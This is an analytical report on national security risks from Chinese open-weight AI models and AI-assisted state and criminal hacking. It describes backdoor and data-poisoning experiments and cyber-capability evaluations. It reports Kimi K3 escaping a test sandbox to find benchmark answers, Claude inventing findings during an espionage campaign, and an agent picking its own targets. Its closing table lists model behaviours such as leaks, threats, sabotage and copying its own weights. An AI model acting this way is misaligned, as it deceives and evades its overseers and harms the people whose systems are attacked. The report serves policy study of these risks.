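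A later experiment suggests that someone other than the developer could plant a backdoor. In 2025 Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that adding about 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to put a simple backdoor into models of several sizes. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. But developers everywhere train on text from the public internet, so an outsider could try to plant a backdoor in an American model as well.

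These experiments show only that backdoors can exist. There is no public evidence that any released Chinese model contains a deliberate one. The nearest thing is a finding by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Just Security, that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the CCP considers sensitive.

When a model writes slightly worse code for people who mention Tibet, the mention looks a bit like a trigger, but a backdoor also requires somebody to have planted the behaviour on purpose. CrowdStrike thought this unlikely and suggested that the flaws were an unintended side effect of political training. A saboteur would probably want a more useful effect. The finding still matters, because a company that ships the faulty code has the same problem whether or not anyone intended it.

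The lack of evidence of backdoors is only moderately reassuring, because ordinary testing is bad at finding rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of setting it off. Just Security is too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things that testers can measure.

Downloaded weights have one advantage for inspectors, who can keep testing the same copy for years. The developer of a hosted model could pass an inspection and quietly change the model the next day, or give one customer a different version from everyone else.

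### Where the data goes

When a company in a rival state hosts the model, the risk to users' data is straightforward. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy, and the authorities there can demand it. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without users' consent, including what they had typed. That doesn't prove that Chinese intelligence read any of it, but an agency with secrets to protect has to act without waiting for proof.

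In response to restrictions on DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not address the main worry, which is that Chinese law lets the state make such demands legally.

The claim that a model built in a rival state is a security threat mostly fails when users download the weights and run the model themselves. An article in Just Security accepts that a Chinese model on a hospital's own server has no built-in connection to Beijing. It also warns that Cursor and Windsurf, two coding platforms, have integrated models from Z.ai, so that "Chinese systems may process millions of fragments" of American companies' code each day. Whether that is a problem depends on whose computers run the model. If an American company runs it on computers it controls in Virginia,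 the code need not go to China.

Two exceptions remain. The first is an agent with internet access, which can send files out if it is hijacked or has a backdoor. The second is the software that comes with a model. Weights are only numbers, but the loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face switch on an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine. Many models use this option, it is not suspicious in itself, and anyone can read the code first. But a careful organisation would check that code as it would any other foreign software.

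### Dangerous capability and the shrinking gap

The capability claim has become much stronger since 2025. To compare models, CAISI borrows a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI set out the formula in May 2026:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

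A gap in test scores is hard to picture, so testers usually convert it into months by finding the older American model that performed equally well. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures. The difference was largely due to the choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private ones, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's estimate is therefore more trustworthy, though it would be better still if outsiders could examine the private tests.

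The gap in cyber ability has narrowed. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading closed models on narrow tests of particular skills and seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. More recent estimates differ by subject. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. In December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated from general benchmarks that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

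*Red Lines* argues that governments should worry less about such gaps and more about what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. This is right for most security questions. A power company under attack gains nothing from knowing that a better American model exists. But defenders can still use the gap to estimate how long they have to fix their systems. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and restricted access to it. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September, according to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and anyone could download it, so the defenders' head start had lasted about five months.

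#### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

The best public evidence on absolute ability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. The model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

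UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. They tested it in a simulation with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers had deliberately included, so a real network could be considerably harder to attack. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

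GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai warned about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Agencies in the United States, Britain and Japan have now published evaluations of Chinese models, which makes it harder to dismiss the concern as American protectionism.

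Some people doubt that these models add much danger. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. A skilled intelligence service may therefore gain little from downloading such a model for free, and the Chinese government could presumably use a Chinese company's model whether or not the company published it. Publishing the weights matters most to everyone else, including criminals, poorer states and the defenders Z.ai wants to help.

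#### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit this danger in its next model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. The results come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

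| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

By these figures, Moonshot met its stated aim. The released version does not beat DeepSeek's model, although the version trained with the material would have. But removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A model that learns to write and debug complicated software probably also learns much of what it needs for hacking, so removing the obvious material has a limited effect. Users could also try to restore the missing skill with further training.

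Moonshot seems to have sacrificed little of the model's general ability. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Other open-weight developers could therefore copy the removal as a precaution without losing much performance, though it would not make a model safe to publish.

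In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Such incidents are usually associated with American models. If a downloaded copy did something similar in ordinary use, Moonshot could not switch it off.

### How far the state directs Chinese developers

*Red Lines* bases much of its case on the nature of the Chinese government. It argues that the CCP treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. It also argues that the CCP "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", so a Chinese company's formal independence would do little to separate it from the state or the military.

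Chinese law gives the state a great deal of power over developers. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values".

Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in other languages, as one would expect if its developer were satisfying a regulator at home. A government running a propaganda campaign against foreigners would presumably have wanted the slant in English and Spanish too.

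Commercial motives explain much of the rest. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and, according to CAISI, was worth about $65 billion by July, with 2025 revenue of $105 million. A company valued so far above its revenue badly needs customers, and giving away model weights is a good way to attract them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also has commercial terms. Just Security reports that businesses offering the model as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

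It is harder to say who decided on the safety measures. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of hacking material could have been the companies' own choices, responses to foreign criticism, or the result of quiet official pressure. The state-run China Daily evidently thought the limits on cyberattacks were worth advertising, since its article *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) presented them as deliberate. This shows approval, but it doesn't show that the government ordered the limits.

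*Red Lines* partly avoids the question by arguing that the spread of Chinese models creates dependence and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This is plausible, but it makes the broader claim hard to disprove, since the models count as a threat whether or not the state directs their developers. Anyone deciding whether to use a particular model needs a more specific account of the risk. The Chinese state demonstrably influences how models answer political questions and could legally demand data from a hosted service, but nobody has shown that it ordered a developer to plant a backdoor or weaken a model's defences against hijacking.

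### The same questions about American models

Which states count as rivals depends on the country, and much of the argument about Chinese models also applies to American models used abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data held in other countries. A European ministry that uses a model hosted by an American company therefore has some of the same concerns about its data, though it may trust American courts more than Chinese ones.

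European officials also worry about losing access to American services. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost the use of a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the case became a standard argument for reducing Europe's dependence on American technology. In 2026 a US directive cut off foreign access to Anthropic's AI models. A foreign customer could lose a service it relied on even if it had broken no rule and there was nothing wrong with the model.

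For a European government, the United States still differs from China. It is a NATO ally, and its companies can challenge their government in court and criticise it in public. But an alliance doesn't guarantee supply, and a hosted model from a friendly country can stop working within hours.

Downloaded model weights keep working whatever their country of origin does. A European hospital might therefore reasonably run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers for work that must never stop, provided that it restricts what the model can access and checks its output. Sending patients' records to a service hosted in China would be much less reasonable. An official rule that treated both as "Chinese AI" would ignore where the model runs, which is the difference that matters most to the hospital.

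## How states and their hackers use AI agents

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude models to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Avoiding Chinese AI would not have protected the victims, because the model was American. This was a case of misuse rather than of rogue agents, because the people running the agents wanted the break-ins.

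### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in six or seven.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: breaking in, using stolen credentials to get further into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes.

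The 80% to 90% figure measures effort and doesn't show who was in control, because a person who spends ten minutes reviewing a plan and approving a break-in has still decided that it will happen. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it weighed different kinds of work, so the figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The security company Irregular, in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, calls the campaign a step change, but notes that having to check Claude's claims slowed the attackers down. They built little that was new apart from the software connecting Claude to ordinary, freely available security tools.

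Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had given them very little to check. Its report doesn't name victims, explain why Anthropic thinks the group worked for the Chinese state, or include indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders in their own networks. Secrecy can be justified, for example to protect victims or an investigation, and Anthropic says it notified the authorities and affected organisations. But the company holds the logs, so the public has to take both the 80% to 90% figure and the attribution largely on trust. The report is somewhat more believable because it describes the model's failures at length, and a company trying only to advertise its product would probably have left them out.

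### What other state hackers have done with AI

Anthropic's next major disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes a Russian-speaking operation that used Claude at every stage of its espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Outsiders had more information this time, because Anthropic named the malware and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

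The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Most worryingly, when security products detected the group's tools, AI agents noticed and rebuilt the tools until they went undetected again. A spy agency used to lose time and money whenever defenders learned to recognise its software, and automation could make that loss trivial. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", since it doesn't show that the rebuilt tools always worked.

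Earlier state experiments were less impressive. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group has found early versions of malware that uses AI after it reaches a victim's computer. One example, LAMEHUG, comes from Fancy Bear, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the security company CrowdStrike concluded that the AI had not made LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. The Russian hackers used LAMEHUG to spy on Ukraine, but the program relied on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which it reached through the American company Hugging Face.

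North Korea has used AI mainly to earn money. Its operatives get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They use AI to create the personas, disguise their faces in video interviews and help with the work, so that one person can hold three or four jobs at once. CSIS attributes about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 to these operations. That seems far too high for the job scheme alone, because it matches the estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, for all North Korean cryptocurrency theft that year. Most of that came from hacking a single exchange, Bybit.

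Smaller countries may also be using AI agents for hacking, though the evidence is thinner. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group called Silent Lynx that had access to the network of Tajikistan's national railway from at least mid-August until early October. The group used one railway employee's credentials to get into the system that Tajik ministries use for official correspondence, and took thousands of documents sent to or processed by the defence ministry. The hackers used Hermes, a freely available agent, running mostly on DeepSeek models.

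CloudSEK, the Singaporean company that found the hackers' exposed server, has medium confidence that the group has ties to Kazakhstan. Its evidence is that the operator wrote in Russian and made test connections through a Kazakh home internet provider. This suggests that the operator was in Kazakhstan, but doesn't establish a connection to the Kazakh government. The targets look like those of an intelligence service, but a private group could have stolen the same documents to sell.

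### Who took the personnel records in Taiwan?

One of the summer's supposed "rogue AI" stories was the theft of about 2,500 personnel records from an Asia-Pacific government by a swarm of AI agents. It is again uncertain who used the agents. The Israeli company Dream announced the theft on August 12 without naming the government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that up to eight agents worked in parallel for four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts, and then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The attackers had built the system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Dream's researchers could not tell which AI model it ran on.

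A person or group outside Taiwan directed the agents, but nobody has publicly established who. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry found clear signs of an "overseas source" but did not mention China. Dream's findings point to a Chinese-language operator, but the company did not attribute the attack to any specific actor (OODA Loop, *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*). Experts suspect hackers from China, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*.

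That suspicion is reasonable, because China has a strong interest in Taiwan's energy supply and its officials. Taiwan also says it faces an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day, though that number presumably includes many automated probes. But Chinese-speaking criminals steal personnel records too, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the "suspected Chinese hackers" were an intelligence service, a contractor or a gang.

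Sources also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) calls the attack fully autonomous in its headline, but Taiwan's ministry said the hackers combined manual operations with help from AI agents. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, calls it "near-autonomous" in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, because people still selected the targets and defined the objectives.

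The ministry and Dream may have seen different parts of the attack. Dream worked from an archive of 1,395 files that the agents had used, which might not include anything a person did by hand on another machine. The figures for accounts and records are Dream's own, and it declined to share its data with Reuters. As with Anthropic's 2025 report, a company that sells AI is the public's main source for how much the AI did.

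### Criminals with the same tools

Some of the most striking cases of 2026 have no known link to a state. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a lone hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. The hacker's 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands, about five per prompt, so the hacker was mostly supervising the AI rather than leaving it to work alone. CSIS also says the hacker directed every stage.

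Anthropic's September report describes comparable damage by criminals who seem to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Other members spent about three weeks attacking further organisations with an AI account key stolen from one victim. The model's developer would at first have seen a legitimate customer's account, which is a problem for any plan to control misuse by checking who signs up.

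Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the case with the least human direction. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a Chinese-speaking hacker sent an agent one instruction and left it to work. When its first line of attack looked unpromising, the agent surveyed other widely used products and picked a new target itself. Unit 42 could study the campaign because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet.

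Journalists often describe cases like this by country, which makes it easy to count them as state activity even when a state's involvement is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* refers to cases "tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen". One of the Chinese operations in Anthropic's report was a workshop for making attack code that, according to CyberScoop, was run by undergraduates, who may or may not have had official customers.

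The next table sets the origin of the model beside what is known about its user.

| Case | Origin of the model | Apparent user | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 targets, 2025 | United States | A group in China | Anthropic's judgement, without published evidence |
| Espionage against Ukraine and drone makers | United States | Russian-speaking hackers | Fairly strong; it fits other reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
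| LAMEHUG | China | Fancy Bear | Fairly strong |
| Tajik railway and ministries | Mostly China | Hackers probably in Kazakhstan | None established |
| Taiwanese personnel records | Unknown | A Chinese-language operator | Suspected, not established |
| Mexican agencies | United States | A lone hacker | None reported |
| Software provider and its 200 customers | United States | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | None reported |

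American models appear often in this table, but that doesn't mean attackers prefer them. Anthropic can monitor how customers use Claude and publishes what it finds, whereas nobody can monitor a downloaded model. Outsiders learned about the Tajik and Taiwanese cases, and about Unit 42's, from files left exposed. The public record therefore mostly covers hackers who used a monitored service or were careless, and the table probably omits the best state operations. Irregular points out that a skilled group could also split its work among several AI companies so that none would see more than a fragment.

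### The warnings of autumn 2026

By autumn, officials in several countries were describing a general increase in AI-assisted attacks. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

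Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to *Double Trouble* by Nippon.com (November 2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or at most about seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts all such breaches, whether or not AI was involved. One flaw in a popular product can also produce hundreds of reports at once, so the whole rise can't be attributed to AI without knowing more about the individual breaches.

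On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). "Targeting" includes both failed and successful attempts.

These warnings are good evidence that attacks have increased, but they show little about what states are doing. A company can report a breach without knowing who was responsible, and criminals looking for money also have good reason to try a cheaper tool. A government could badly misjudge the situation if it read the Japanese figures as a foreign offensive.

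### Faster and cheaper, or something new?

CSIS and the NCSC both think that AI has so far mainly made familiar attacks more efficient. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's figure that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, but adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. It expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because they can check the AI's output and put it to use. Elite state hackers already have the skills, and beginners can't tell when the AI is wrong.

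The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expects a larger change. Its paper *Tipping the Scales* (2025) attributes the modest part cyberattacks played in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the labour they require. A sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when an army needs it. According to Just Security, Russian operations became noticeably cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the hackers used up what they had prepared. AI that could run a whole attack without people would remove that limit, but it would also give officials less time to call an attack off. CNAS thinks attackers would benefit more than defenders, partly because attackers can tolerate an unreliable system that damages the wrong thing.

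The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, takes a position between the two. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, finds that AI lets attackers "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks", which is close to the CSIS view. But it also describes an emerging trend of agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. One of its examples is a hacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February. This example offers only limited support for the CNAS view, because the devices attacked had weak passwords and no second login check.

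Both camps made some of their main claims before the evidence changed. CNAS published its forecast two months before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign, and fully automated attacks still haven't become normal. CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" before the Taiwanese case became public, and that description is now out of date, even if people chose the targets in Taiwan.

The two positions are also less opposed than they sound, because a large enough gain in efficiency can change what a small team can attempt. If AI takes over a share *s* of the labour in each operation, and skilled people are the only limit, the same team can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many operations. Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% would mean five to ten times as many. If checking the AI's mistakes doubles the work left for people, the increase falls to between two and a half and five times. Ten hackers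 could then do what used to take 25 to 50, even though each attack was of a familiar kind.

It is still disputed whether AI also lets people succeed against targets that were previously beyond them. Anthropic says it does, claiming in its September report that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Misuse looks more ordinary in a broader sample of 832 accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malware, while only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

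Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- **The attacker's earlier record.** If groups that used to fail against well-defended networks began to get in, CNAS would be right about something important. The Mexican case doesn't show this, because CSIS describes the operator as already capable.
- **Victims per skilled person.** The 200 customers of one software provider are suggestive, but a single breach could reach many companies before AI agents existed. In 2023 the criminal group Clop stole data from more than 2,000 organisations through one file-transfer product.
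- **Useful work without supervision.** Investigators would need to report how long agents kept making progress after people stopped giving instructions, and how often they got stuck. Unit 42's agent chose its own targets, but choosing a target is much easier than getting into it.
- **The share of attacks that basic precautions would have stopped.** The NCSC puts this at nearly all. If it fell sharply while defenders' habits stayed the same, the efficiency view would be in trouble.

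The last is the most practical, because national cyber agencies already investigate enough breaches to track it from year to year. The evidence so far supports what CSIS and the NCSC say about the attacks themselves, and CNAS's expectation that fewer people would be needed to carry them out. CNAS's prediction about war is harder to test, because most of the known operations stole information or money. The ability to copy a ministry's files for weeks does not show that an agent could shut down a railway when an invasion begins.

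## The harms that could reach national level

A harm becomes a national security matter when it damages something a state exists to protect, such as its defences, its government or its people's power and water supply, and the victims and the police cannot put it right on their own. A 2016 US presidential directive set a similar test for cyber incidents, classing them as significant if they were likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, civil liberties, public confidence, or public health and safety.

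Money is only a rough guide to whether a harm reaches national level. Stealing 100 million shoppers' card details is an enormous crime, but the banks can cancel the cards. A criminal might pay very little for a page naming a country's undercover officers, yet no one can undo its loss. The dollar threshold that Stix and colleagues took from US risk planning therefore works better for blackouts than for stolen secrets.

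A harm can also become national by spreading. If ransomware closes one hospital for a week, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but they can't if it closes every hospital in the region. A fault in widely used software, including an AI model with many users, is therefore more dangerous than separate faults that affect as many organisations, because it can affect them all at once.

By this test, none of the break-ins by agents under evaluation in 2026 was a national harm. The theft of drone designs from companies in and around Ukraine probably was one, because it could weaken a country's defence in wartime.

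| Harm | Through a rogue agent | Through a rival state's model or hackers | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of essential services | An agent damages live systems, or frightens their owner into shutting them down | Hackers time an attack for a crisis | Projected for AI, though it has happened without AI |
| Theft of secrets | An agent copies files that help with its task | Spies steal with AI's help, or a hosted model collects what users type | Has happened |
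| Sabotage or leaks inside government | A misaligned model misuses its access | A model with a backdoor serves as a planted spy | Projected, with some support from experiments |
| Mistaken military or intelligence decisions | An agent circulates or acts on false information without authority | A model, or propaganda in its training data, slants the advice | Nearly happened, through an ordinary error |
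| Help towards mass-casualty weapons | Hard to imagine without human accomplices | Anyone can download a capable model and strip its safeguards | Projected |

### How practitioners rank the threats

National security practitioners worry most about adversaries misusing AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Asked for their top three AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of decisions to AI got 39% each.

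That order fits the record of 2026, in which people with AI tools stole far more than uninstructed agents did. But the respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was still 33%. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Among those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the actual risk at or above the acceptable level.

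The sample was not representative. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, which probably favoured people who already thought AI was important. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, although the report's foreword suggests that the sample size guarded against it. All the respondents were based in the United States. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials are seriously concerned, but weak evidence of how common that concern is.

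The survey closed on July 15, the day before Hugging Face announced its intrusion, so the answers don't reflect the incidents that made rogue agents widely known. Even then, 26% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect an agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Another 48% said it would depend entirely on how the operators had set up the system.

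### Disruption of essential services

No AI agent is publicly known to have shut down a country's power, water or payments, but two past failures show how a fairly ordinary problem can cause disruption on that scale. In 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company closed the line for several days because it couldn't be sure how far they had got, and filling stations ran dry. In July 2024, without any attack, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

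A rogue agent could cause an outage without any skill with industrial equipment. If it strayed into a utility's office network while looking for something else, the utility might shut down as a precaution. If it had legitimate maintenance access, it could send a bad change to thousands of machines at once. This partly answers the sceptics' point that an agent able to break into servers can't necessarily keep a country's electricity off. They are still right about duration, because outages of this kind tend to end within days when nobody is working to prolong them.

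A hostile state would try to prolong disruptions to infrastructure and would choose when to cause them. In 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. AI agents could help a state maintain access to many more networks, and the FBI's December warning shows that attackers are already using AI against these sectors. A Chinese-built model running inside a power company is a much less direct danger, because it could do this kind of harm only if it had a working backdoor or someone hijacked it.

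The best protection may be the ability to work without computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A utility loses this protection if it dismisses the people who know how to do that. In the survey, 90% of those asked rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical or high risk, and respondents expected attackers to benefit before defenders.

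### Theft of secrets

Rogue AI agents have already stolen confidential material, and so have state hackers using AI. A spy agency steals a weapon design to use it, while a rogue agent may copy the same design to finish a task and leave it on a forgotten server where no rival ever looks. Even then, the government that lost the design can't prove that nobody read it, so it may still have to change its codes, withdraw its officers or redesign the weapon.

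AI companies are targets as well. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A rival that stole a restricted model's weights would get the model's abilities without the developer's monitoring and without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

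AI can also combine public material into something close to a secret. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to help build a system for tracking US naval forces. The system drew on ships' transponder identifiers, queries for commercial satellite images and information about military personnel. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources. Classification does little to prevent this because the source material is already public.

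Encryption and networks kept separate from the internet are the main limits on the damage to material that really is secret. In December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If that ability spread to hostile states or to downloadable models, thieves might be able to read encrypted files they had copied years earlier. The companies withheld their methods, saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

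### When the insider is an AI model

Network defences are designed mainly to keep intruders out, so they do little against insiders. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive posts as they treat employees with security clearances. They start from the US government's definition of insider risk, which is the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. The harm may come through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, or the loss or degradation of a department's resources or capabilities.

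This definition requires an insider to have authorised access and do something that can damage national security, but it doesn't require malice. An official who leaves a secret file on a train is an insider risk, and so is one who leaks it out of conscience. The argument can therefore include AI without settling whether a model intends anything, a question that complicates the standard formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Insider risk is also broader than the agencies' later term, "control incident", because it includes a hijacked agent that gives away secrets as an unwitting insider, even though the agent's action counts as instructed.

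AI models already have access to sensitive US government data. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, where staff can create agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks. The National Security Agency reportedly uses a limited-release model to look for exploitable weaknesses, so that model may contain information about weak points in the government's own defences.

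For the second element, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviour that researchers have seen in models to the harms that human insiders cause:

| Behaviour seen in models | Equivalent harm from an insider |
|---|---|
| Covertly reporting supposed wrongdoing to outsiders | A leak |
| Threatening to reveal information in order to get its way | A leak |
| Tampering with a task or system | Sabotage |
| Copying its own weights elsewhere | Disclosure or theft of government property |
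| Making a mistake with classified material | A "spill", or accidental disclosure |

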